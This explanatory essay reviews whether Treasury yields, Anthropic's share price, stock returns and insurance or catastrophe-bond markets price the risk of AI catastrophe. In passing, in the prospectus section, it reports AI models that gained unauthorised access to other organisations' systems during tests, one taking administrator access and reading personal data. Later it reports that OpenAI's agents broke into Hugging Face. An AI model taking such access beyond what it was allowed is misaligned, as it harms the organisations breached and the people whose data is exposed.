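Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, offers an explanation that doesn't require pessimism. If AI mainly enriches people who save a lot, good news about AI increases the savings available to invest. In the January 2026 version of the paper, this wealth lowers the return that investors require. Both this explanation and Maresca's model, in which anxious workers want safe bonds, fit the good-news pattern.

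Caballero's later work weakens the explanation. According to the current abstract, optimism about AI raises investment and pushes the real interest rate up during the boom. The rate is lower only later, once the economy has built up enough capital. If this is right, good news should raise short-term real yields and lower long-term ones. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on inflation-protected bonds fell at every maturity around good-news releases, and most at the shortest. Share prices are also a problem for the explanation, because AI news can't make shareholders save much more if it hardly changes the value of their shares.

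### Safer government finances

Another explanation is that faster growth makes the US government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, 2026) starts from Congressional Budget Office estimates. If productivity growth runs 0.1 percentage points a year below expectations for a decade, tax revenue falls by $572 billion, but spending on programmes such as pensions and health care falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, and most of the extra revenue improves the budget balance.

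Kung and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. Nominal Treasury yields would then fall by about 70 basis points, although the notes to their article give 101 basis points for the same case. Around 17 releases, they found that the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days and by 9 over fifteen. If the 70-basis-point figure is right, these declines require investors to raise their forecast of yearly growth by only about 0.01 percentage points with each release. This explanation is attractive mainly because investors could easily make a revision that small.

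The other evidence gives this explanation less support. If investors thought the government had become a safer borrower, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, and the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around good news. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance, and the gap did not widen. Yields also fell most on short-term inflation-protected bonds, which the government is almost certain to repay anyway. Expected inflation fell more consistently around the disappointing releases than around the good ones, whereas Kung and colleagues expect it to fall when AI does well.

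Politics could also keep AI-driven growth from repairing the budget. Kung and colleagues point out that Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 and used up the surpluses that growth in the late 1990s had produced. Bondholders who count on AI to repair the budget have to assume that Congress won't do the same again.

### Closed and open models

Nearly all the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's list were closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases from late 2022 to August 2025. Using a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, he found that the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13–18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11–15 around open ones. The difference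 between the two is statistically significant (p < 0.01), though the rise around open releases is less certain. For all 47 releases together, the effect is roughly zero.

Open models tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren found that a model's performance, its distance from the best model of the day, and its country of origin did not explain the pattern. The direction of the Metaculus forecast did not explain it either, which weakens the finding that yields fall around good news, although opposite reactions to open and closed models could hide that effect in a mixed sample. Andrews and Farboodi later added 14 releases by Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek to their own list, and yields still fell around good news, but with weaker statistical support.

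If Björkegren's result is right, it is evidence against the budget explanation, because a useful open model should also raise growth and tax revenue. The result fits explanations based on who gets the money. A closed model mostly enriches its maker's shareholders, who save a lot, while an open one spreads the gains and may lead many companies to borrow and invest. The result also fits a fear that open models are more dangerous because nobody can withdraw them after release, since a higher chance of extinction raises yields. Björkegren doesn't claim to know which explanation is right.

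There is also a good chance that the pattern is partly accidental. His 47 windows of 31 trading days total more than 1,400 days, but the period has only about 700. The average day therefore falls in about two windows, often one of each kind. On such days, his statistical method has to split the change in yields between two releases that supposedly had opposite effects. His standard errors also assume a fairly large sample, which Andrews and Farboodi's main tests do not, though his permutation tests give broadly similar results.

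### Why yields have risen anyway

The neutral interest rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates put it about one percentage point higher than in 2020. Some economists attribute the rise to AI, because faster growth from AI would increase demand for capital. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, tested this explanation using four daily series of neutral rate estimates derived from Treasury bond prices. They added up the changes in each series over three-day windows around 26 AI releases.

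The four estimates rose by 96 to 147 basis points from their lows in 2020 and 2021 to the end of September 2025. They fell by 23 to 35 basis points within the windows around AI model releases, so the releases can't explain the rise, which would have been somewhat larger without those days. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and the estimates fell around Federal Reserve meetings.

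Some of the fall in yields around AI releases probably came from a drop in the extra yield investors demand for the risk of holding long-term bonds, rather than from lower expectations of the neutral rate. The real yield on a five-year loan starting five years ahead fell by about 63 basis points in the AI windows, more than twice the average fall in the estimated neutral rate for the same years. The budget explanation of Kung and colleagues works through this extra yield, so it could explain some of the fall in yields but not the fall in the neutral rate itself.

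Christensen and Rudebusch mention another possible cause, Kevin Warsh's view that AI will hold down inflation and let the Federal Reserve keep interest rates lower. But Warsh became the Fed's chair only in 2026, after their sample ended, so investors could hardly have been reacting to his policies.

Christensen and Rudebusch's result doesn't rule out AI raising interest rates in other ways. Companies borrow for data centres throughout the year, so the pressure that De Vere and colleagues expect from AI bonds need not appear around model releases. Much of the borrowing also came after Christensen and Rudebusch's sample ended, as AI companies began to issue far more bonds in the autumn of 2025. MSCI reports that long-term Treasury yields were at multi-year highs by September 2026, but doubts that AI debt is the main reason. Each new model might lower yields a little while the borrowing to build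 the next one raises them.

Yields could also drift up between releases without any borrowing. Investors who have seen several impressive models will expect another, so each week without one slightly disappoints them and yields edge up. Adding up the falls around releases would then overstate how much investors had changed their minds, which may be why Andrews and Farboodi's totals look so implausible.

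### What a better test would need

The easiest improvement is to measure yield changes over a shorter window around each release. Suppose the ten-year yield moves by about 6 basis points on a typical day. Over 31 trading days, random moves add up to about 33 basis points. Averaging 30 separate windows still leaves about 6 basis points of noise, enough to hide a true effect of 5 basis points. Detecting that effect with 31-day windows would take about 180 releases. With three-day windows, the noise is about 10 basis points per release, and 17 releases would be enough.

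A short window around a release misses whatever investors learned earlier. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, prediction-market odds on its release date began to move four days ahead, and information about its quality had been coming out gradually for months. In Christensen and Rudebusch's three-day windows, the ten-year yield still fell by an average of about 4 basis points per release. This evidence is statistically weak, but it suggests that at least part of the fall in the longer windows is real.

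A release date shows when a model came out but not how much better it was than investors had expected. Forecasts collected the day before and the day after each release, especially from bond traders, would measure this surprise better. The dates also need checking. Christensen and Rudebusch found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came out on 11 December 2024, seven weeks before the date in Andrews and Farboodi's list.

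Government bonds in other countries could help distinguish these explanations. If AI news makes the US government a safer borrower, American yields should fall more than German or Japanese ones. If it makes rich people save more, yields should fall wherever they invest.

The 2026 model releases provide a fresh sample for testing Andrews and Farboodi's finding. They first circulated their paper in July 2025, so they had already seen many of the yields before they settled on the final tests. A researcher could apply their choice of laboratories, their 15-day window and their way of sorting good news from bad to the 2026 releases without adjustment. Sixteen releases, as many as in 2025, would still be too few to settle whether the finding holds, but a rise in yields around the good-news releases would cast serious doubt on it.

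## Do share prices reflect the dangers of AI?

Unlike Treasury bonds, shares can show whether investors pay less for a particular company because its product is dangerous. Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages describe risks to investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned there that advanced AI, without enough safeguards and oversight, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Three weeks later, investors paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company had first suggested.

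### What a warning in a prospectus is for

Some AI developers write long risk sections when they list their shares, but length is a poor measure of danger. SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks when it listed in June. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Yet Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and hardly anyone considers its machines a threat to civilisation. Meta's section may be shorter only because the company listed in 2012 and lawyers have since become more cautious.

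Most of Anthropic's risk section is about harm to Anthropic. The company said that a serious accident with anyone's AI could bring public anger and strict new rules, which would hurt its business. It also said that its models may improve faster than its safety measures. It reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and that one of them used a password it had found to take administrator access and read someone's personal information. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that extinction comes up only briefly and that Anthropic plays down the danger.

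The emphasis follows from American law, which requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main risks to investors. If a prospectus leaves out something important, buyers can sue the company for their losses, even if the omission was an honest mistake. If Anthropic had not mentioned AI accidents and one had then cut the share price from $83 to $50, the buyers of all 980 million shares could have claimed about $32 billion. Because Anthropic did warn them, it can reply that they knew the risk. American courts have also found that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, so Anthropic had a good reason to disclose the four break-ins.

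In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, says companies commonly list a wide range of risks. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic's warning about existential risk carries more weight in a prospectus because the company can be sued over what it writes there, whereas talk of extinction used to be an easy way to stand out from rivals. This is only half right, because a company can face costly lawsuits for warning too little but rarely gets into trouble for warning too much. It would therefore include the same sentence about existential risk whether its managers put the chance at 0.1% or 20%.

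The warning was also old news, since Anthropic's founders had talked about existential risk for years. But shortly before the listing, investors learned that Anthropic's revenue had grown by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, slower growth than many had hoped for. Thezvi estimates from prediction markets that this news lowered the company's expected value by about 4%.

### The first weeks of trading

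Anthropic had no share price before 19 November, so nobody can test how its price reacted to the warning. The table shows what happened afterwards.

| Date | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offer price |
| 19 November | $111.50 | First trade |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First close |
| 20 November | $88.91 | Close on a day when the Nasdaq fell by more than 5% |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest price |
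| 1 December | $110.76 | Close after a fourth daily rise |
| 3 December | $121.04 | Record close |

Commentators explained these moves without mentioning catastrophe. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reports that employees and early investors were allowed to sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, almost a third as many as the company sold in the offering. The shares recovered as investors expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq-100 index, which would oblige funds that track it to buy the stock. According to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*, analysts at the investment bank Baird wrote that Anthropic embodies people's deepest fears as well as their boldest dreams, but they set a price target of $125 and expected the shares to beat the market.

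Even a large chance of extinction would be hard to see in these prices. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had put the odds of AI causing human extinction at more than 10%. If buyers who had ignored the danger came to see a 10% chance that everyone would die before Anthropic earned most of its profits, an $83 share would lose about $8.30, close to the $8.26 that Anthropic's share lost on its second day of trading.

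Comparing Anthropic with other investments doesn't show whether prices reflect the risk that AI kills everyone either, because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if that happened. Some of its debt yields about 8.5%, and the part of that yield above the Treasury yield compensates lenders for the risk that Anthropic fails while they are still alive.

A smaller disaster is easier to price, because Anthropic could face lawsuits or a ban while other companies carried on. Investors might also pay less if they expected the company to give up profits for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public-benefit corporation could have this effect. Outside shareholders could do little to stop the company from giving up profits, since the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on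 ordinary matters. However, thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Investors who read it the same way had little reason to demand a discount. The high offer price suggests that few demanded one, but nobody knows what the price would have been without the public-benefit status.

### Do shares that react to AI-risk news earn more?

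*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) compares companies instead of studying one. The reasoning behind the carbon premium also applies here, since investors who fear a danger should want a higher return on shares exposed to it.

Shen started with 387,051 articles that the *Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a word such as "threat" or "fear". A statistical program sorted the vocabulary of these articles into 18 topics, and Shen kept the 14 with enough articles about harm from AI. Shen matched these topics to the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, to measure the daily amount of news about each domain. Shen then estimated how strongly each American share moved with unexpected changes in that news, and checked whether the shares that moved most with it earned more in the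 following month.

Only news about misinformation had a consistent effect. After Shen adjusted for other known influences on returns, shares that tended to rise most with such news earned 0.49–0.57% a month (6–7% a year) more than shares that tended to rise least or to fall. The result was statistically significant in all 30 versions of a further test. Shen found no reliable effect for news about privacy and security, malicious use, or social and environmental harm. Malicious use is the closest to catastrophe of the domains Shen tested, because it includes autonomous weapons.

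The study can't show whether investors price the risk of losing control of AI. No topic matched the domain that covers failures of AI systems, so Shen could not test it. Some of the articles were relevant, including one about a "Godfather of AI" who feared human extinction, but the sorting method probably scattered them among topics mostly about other things.

The finding about misinformation may instead reflect news about AI policy. The measure tracks the amount of news on a single topic, the only one that counted towards misinformation. The matching method assigned that topic 36% to misinformation, 34% to social and environmental harm, and 30% to malicious use. Coverage peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies. Shen concludes that heavy coverage tends to mean that AI policy is becoming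 clearer, and that investors want a higher return on companies that suffer when it is unclear. Companies that invest heavily were more exposed, which fits this explanation.

The early data are also sparse. The newspaper published roughly 120 AI-risk articles in 2016, or 0.31% of its output, so most days had none. Shen's result holds for the period before ChatGPT, but much of that period had little AI-risk news.

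### Buying AI shares as insurance against AI

People who fear AI might pay more for AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models ordinary households that buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, though AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper.

In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50% richer but halves households' share of it. Their consumption falls by a quarter, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The owners of private stakes in AI companies gain the most. The public cannot buy these stakes, but listed AI shares are a partial substitute. After the leap, their dividends are 3.2 times as high, while those of other shares are 1.2 times as high.

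AI shares pay more after the leap, when households need the money most. Chen sets γ, which plays the same part in his model as η does in Ramsey's formula, at 4. A dollar is then worth 0.75^−4, or about 3.2, times as much to a household whose consumption has fallen by a quarter. An AI share that paid $1 before the leap pays $3.20 after it, which is worth about as much to the household as $10 would have been before. For other shares that paid $1 before the leap, the equivalent is about $3.80.

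The table gives Chen's price-dividend ratios, which show how much investors pay for each dollar of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
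| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. Other shares also become more expensive, because households want to save more when they fear losing income.

The possibility of extinction narrows the price gap between AI shares and other shares, because AI shares can't insure investors against a singularity that kills them. If the yearly chance of a singularity were 1% and one singularity in five killed everyone, the yearly chance of extinction would be 0.2%, and AI shares would cost 23% less than if everyone always survived. Different risks can therefore produce the same price ratio. AI shares cost 1.7 times as much as others if there is a 0.8% yearly chance of a singularity that everyone survives, and also if there is a 1% yearly chance of one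 with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

The model may explain some of the enthusiasm for AI shares, but it isn't strong evidence that fear drives their prices. The richest tenth of American households own the great majority of shares, and they depend less on wages than others do, so they have less reason to buy AI shares as insurance. Investors who expect AI companies to earn large profits would also pay high prices. Chen's price-dividend ratios are far below real ones, as the S&P 500 has traded at more than 60 times its dividends in recent years. At best, the model can help explain the valuation gap between AI shares and others.

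Chen's paper also needs more checking than most. He wrote the preface and most of an appendix, but the agents worked out the mathematics and wrote the rest from his outline. He reports that they missed relevant research, including Andrews and Farboodi's work on bond yields, and wrongly treated consumption after extinction as zero instead of undefined. One of the main results is incorrect as written because it holds only without any risk of extinction. It describes when people who cannot insure themselves would rather block AI, even if AI makes society richer overall. Chen blames his own instructions for this error, which the agents assigned to find mistakes also missed. The agents did catch others, such as a chart based on invented data. The basic comparison between AI shares and others doesn't depend on the faulty result, and reworking the equations gives the same ratios for a 1% chance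 with no extinction.

### The fall in AI shares since October

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. On 20 November it fell by 5.28% and erased its gains for the year, according to The Standard (2026). By then, seven of the largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in value in about six weeks. On 25 November, the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its October record, and an index of chip companies was 43% below its June peak, according to CNA (2026).

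Share prices soon recovered much of the loss. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) puts the S&P 500 at 7,404 on 1 December, about 5% below its October record, compared with 11.6% below on 20 November. But the recovery was uneven. On 4 December, the Nasdaq was down nearly 2% and Nvidia more than 7%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

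| Reported cause | What worried investors | Connection with catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | AI companies may fail to repay their loans | None |
| Returns on spending | AI revenue may not cover the cost of data centres | None |
| US midterm elections | Democrats may regulate AI and slow construction | Indirect, if voters fear AI |
| Nvidia's leadership | Turmoil at the main supplier of AI chips | None |
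| Inflation and interest rates | Higher rates reduce the present value of future profits | None in this case |
| Tariffs | Imported equipment may cost more | None |

Debt and doubts about returns probably mattered most. Fakti.bg (2026), citing Axios, reports that technology companies could invest up to $7 trillion in infrastructure by 2030, while forecasts of the revenue from it reach only $3.6 trillion. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, rose to almost 18%. A yield that high means investors seriously fear that CoreWeave will default, which could happen even if AI posed no danger.

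Investors may also have become less willing to take risks. Dell fell by 5.7% on 25 November, after it raised its forecasts for revenue and profit. This fits Cochrane's finding that share prices often move because investors want a higher return, even when there is no bad news about profits. It is also a reason to be cautious about journalists' lists of causes. They have to explain each day's move within hours and can't observe what would have happened without the elections or the tariffs.

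In theory, fear of extinction should raise interest rates, but investors had other reasons to expect higher rates that autumn. American inflation rose in October, and by early December traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that month.

The fall in AI shares after the Democrats' election victories is the best evidence that investors price the risk of catastrophe, but it is weak evidence. Steve Sostick, an analyst at Interactive Brokers quoted by The Standard, said the results showed that American voters "are not fans of artificial intelligence". He pointed to local votes to restrict data centres, which people often oppose because of electricity prices, water use and noise. Some voters may also fear losing control of AI, but investors who sold shares over the elections were pricing the cost of regulation. If that regulation makes a catastrophe less likely, AI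 shares fell partly because the world had become safer.

Chen's model gives a similar result. If the yearly chance of a singularity falls from 1% to 0.5%, AI shares lose 42% of their value and other shares 17%, because households need less insurance. A government promise to tax AI's winners and compensate everyone else would also lower AI share prices. This autumn's losses followed a roughly similar pattern, with AI shares falling much further than the rest. But a loss of confidence in AI profits would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that investors had become less afraid.

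### Breaches, pauses and calls to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, and Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September. An event study could test whether share prices moved near these dates. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had listed shares, so a researcher would have to use the shares of related companies, such as Nvidia or SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder.

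It isn't obvious which way those shares should move. A break-in by AI agents is bad news about safety, but it also shows that they are very capable, which may attract customers. A pause at OpenAI could help its rivals and hurt its chip suppliers. If investors believed that Amodei's call would lead to a real slowdown, Nvidia's shares should have fallen, even though a slowdown would probably make the world safer.

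Any reaction to the danger itself would also be small. Suppose the Hugging Face breach raised investors' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 6%. A share that would be worthless after the catastrophe should fall about 1%. If the share typically moves 2% a day for other reasons, a researcher would need about 16 similar events to detect the effect.

Index levels are a cruder check. The Nasdaq Composite set its record on 6 October, after the breach, the pauses and the calls for a slowdown. It had therefore more than regained any losses from those days, although it might have risen further without those events. Chip shares are less reassuring because their index peaked in June, but that was before the breach, so the breach can't have started the decline.

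Investors reacted to an AI danger in December. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on theoretical attacks against two widely used methods of encryption. On 2 December, Anthropic and seven other technology companies urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption. The next day, shares in the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike each rose by about 13%, and Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell by about 11% to around $52,000, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High*. There are about 20 million bitcoins, so their owners lost roughly $130 billion. Anthropic's value rose by about $140 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

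CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site. The price moves came three days after the papers, and Anthropic's shares had already been rising for several days for other reasons, so the research can't explain the whole gain. American agencies saw no immediate threat to existing encryption. Publishing the attacks may even make people safer by giving them time to switch to other encryption.

Anthropic's shares still reached a record despite this danger, which most directly threatened other people's property. Investors could act on the danger because they knew which assets it threatened and which companies sold protection, whereas no listed company sells protection against human extinction.

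## Can insurance and liability put a price on an AI catastrophe?

Homeowners can insure against hurricanes, and the premium is a rough price for the risk. AI developers can buy hardly any cover against a catastrophe. According to CBS News, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that a catastrophe might be too large for any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" to cover. Lawyers, insurers and researchers have proposed bonds, new liability rules and government schemes to make up for the lack of insurance.

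### What an insurer needs before it can quote a premium

An insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. For house fires, it can look at decades of claims. Hurricanes are rarer, so insurers rely on models that simulate thousands of storms and the damage each would do to insured houses.

Insurers have neither a long record nor a good model for AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims come from much weaker agents. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers test each system instead of relying on past claims, much as security firms try to break into a client's network. Tests can show how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, but they are a poor guide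 to failures nobody has seen yet.

Insurers also need losses that don't all arrive at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $100 million a year and almost never more than $130 million. If a single cause triggers every claim at once, the average payout is still $100 million a year, or $10,000 per policy, but the insurer needs $10 billion available for the year it happens. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital alone costs $80,000 per policy, eight times the average payout. AI is closer to the second case, because more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues. A flaw in one provider's model could reach thousands of insured companies in a day.

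Insurers can always meet their last requirement, a cap on what they might have to pay, by writing a limit into the policy. The limit makes the policy safe to sell because someone else bears the losses above it.

### What insurers cover and exclude now

Many American insurers use standard forms written by Verisk, a data company. In January 2026, Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which it defines as systems that learn from data and can create content or responses. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the widest, which removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a company's general liability policy. The other two remove parts of the same cover. Some insurers wanted broader exclusions. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate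 policies*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, and WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI.

The number of AI exclusions that insurers have filed overstates how much cover they have withdrawn. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed across 49 states by the middle of 2026. But AIG says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, so a filing doesn't show that an insurer plans to use the exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to buy cover elsewhere.

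For now, most insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it. The broker Aon puts the silent share at over 90%. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July, the victim's cyber policy would probably pay, because such policies usually cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) expects the company that built the AI agents to find it harder to claim, since its policies may require a wrongful act by the company or a "system failure" as the policy defines it. Premiums for silent cover can't reflect the danger of AI, because the insurer never calculated it.

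A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Some specialist policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most advanced AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself.

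Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it was 30 times Munich Re's limit. Anthropic's insurance did not pay the full amount, and Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, which is a reason for some caution about the date.

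### How a catastrophe bond works

When a risk is too large for insurers, they can pass some of it to investors through a catastrophe bond. A typical deal for $100 million of hurricane cover over three years would work like this:

1. The insurer that wants the cover, known as the sponsor, sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that exists only for this deal.
2. The vehicle sells $100 million of bonds and keeps the money in safe assets such as Treasury bills, where it is available even if the sponsor goes bankrupt.
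3. The sponsor pays a yearly spread of 6%, or $6 million, which goes to the investors together with the interest on the safe assets. If that interest is 4%, investors receive $10 million a year.
4. If no hurricane meets the conditions in the contract, known as the trigger, investors get their $100 million back after three years. If one does, the vehicle pays some or all of the money to the sponsor.

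Suppose the modeled chance of a hurricane that would wipe out a $100 million bond is 2% a year. The expected loss is $2 million a year, but the sponsor pays $6 million a year for its cover. The extra $4 million compensates investors for the risk of a total loss and for the possibility that the models are wrong.

The spread alone therefore gives only a rough idea of the odds. Historical spreads have been about two to five times the expected loss, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). For a bond with a 6% spread, the yearly chance of a total loss could be from 1.2% to 3%.

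### Could investors carry the risk of an AI catastrophe?

Insurers are considering catastrophe bonds of up to $1 billion for AI data centres, but Singh reports in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* that these would mainly cover events such as earthquakes and hurricanes. They would not pay out if an AI running in the data centre shut down a power grid.

AI Frontiers proposes that developers sponsor bonds against catastrophes their systems cause. The hardest part is deciding what should trigger a payout. A court award of damages above some level would be an accurate trigger but might take years. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set threshold, would be a fast trigger but might release the money after a harmless incident or miss a disaster. A bond could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody would then have to prove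 which company was at fault, but a careless developer would share the cost with careful ones. AI Frontiers suggests a mixture, in which a measurable event freezes the money and a court later decides who gets it.

No AI catastrophe bonds exist yet, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes this to the lack of an accepted trigger. An outage at a model provider is easy to measure, for example, but its length may have little to do with how much insurers have to pay.

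The likely buyers of AI catastrophe bonds are hedge funds and specialist funds that already hold hurricane bonds. They like hurricane bonds partly because storms have little to do with share prices. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI shares as well, so investors would lose money on the bonds when they most needed it. If a dollar were worth three times as much to them after a catastrophe as in normal times, they would want a 6% spread to cover a 2% expected loss, even if they were sure of the odds. AI Frontiers points out that they could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but such bets can lose money quickly. Someone who bet $100 against Anthropic at its low on 25 November 2026 would have lost $64 by 3 December.

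AI Frontiers guesses that the expected loss would be 2% of the cover each year and that developers would have to pay premiums of 10–14%, five to seven times as much. In its example, five developers each pay $10 million a year, and the combined $50 million buys $350–500 million of cover. The market might then grow to $3–5 billion within years.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $1 trillion loss it could pay |
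|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's limit for one AI policy | $50 million | 0.005% |
| OpenAI's cover for AI risks, October 2025 | $300 million | 0.03% |
| First AI catastrophe bonds, as proposed | $350–500 million | 0.04–0.05% |
| Later AI catastrophe bonds, as hoped | $3–5 billion | 0.3–0.5% |
| All catastrophe bonds and similar investments in 2025 | $136 billion | 14% |

The last figure is Aon's record total for 2025, reported in The Business Times' *Hedge fund money is reshaping a 180-year-old insurance model*. Nearly all of that money already covers other risks, mostly natural disasters. Even if investors provided $1 trillion for AI, cover at 10–14% would cost $100–140 billion a year, about one and a half to two times Anthropic's annualized revenue in its latest quarter.

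The bonds are also meant to make AI safer. Each developer's payment would rise or fall with an independent rating of its safety practices, much as a borrower's interest rate depends on its credit rating. At the proposed scale, the incentive would be tiny. A developer with $80 million of cover would save about $3 million a year by moving from the worst rate to the best, less than Anthropic's revenue for half an hour. Larger bonds would give a stronger incentive, but Trout and colleagues doubt that investors know enough about the developers' systems to price such bonds without costly testing and auditing. Even for cyber risk, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

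AI Frontiers argues that a failed sale would also be informative, because it would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. But investors might refuse to buy because they don't trust the trigger or can't tell a 0.2% chance from a 5% one, and a failed sale wouldn't show which reason applied.

### Making companies pay for damage they could never afford

Courts can make a company pay after an accident, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed that courts charge AI developers for the risk of such a catastrophe when smaller accidents happen. If an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for, and the accident could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took.

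If p is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, and q is the yearly chance of a near miss that ends in a court judgment, the extra damages should be

D = p × L / q.

Suppose a system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a one-in-ten chance of a near miss. The expected damage from the catastrophe is $10 billion a year. Punitive damages of $100 billion per near miss would cost the developer an expected $10 billion a year, so it would have a reason to spend up to that much each year on removing the danger.

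The idea is clever because nobody has to collect money after the catastrophe. It works best when near misses are common, since each award can then be smaller. If a catastrophe came without warning, the developer would never pay, and a developer that hid half its near misses would pay half as much. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages. If the near miss did $100 million of harm, Weil's award in the example would be 1,000 times that amount. The proposal would therefore probably need new legislation, which might still face a constitutional challenge.

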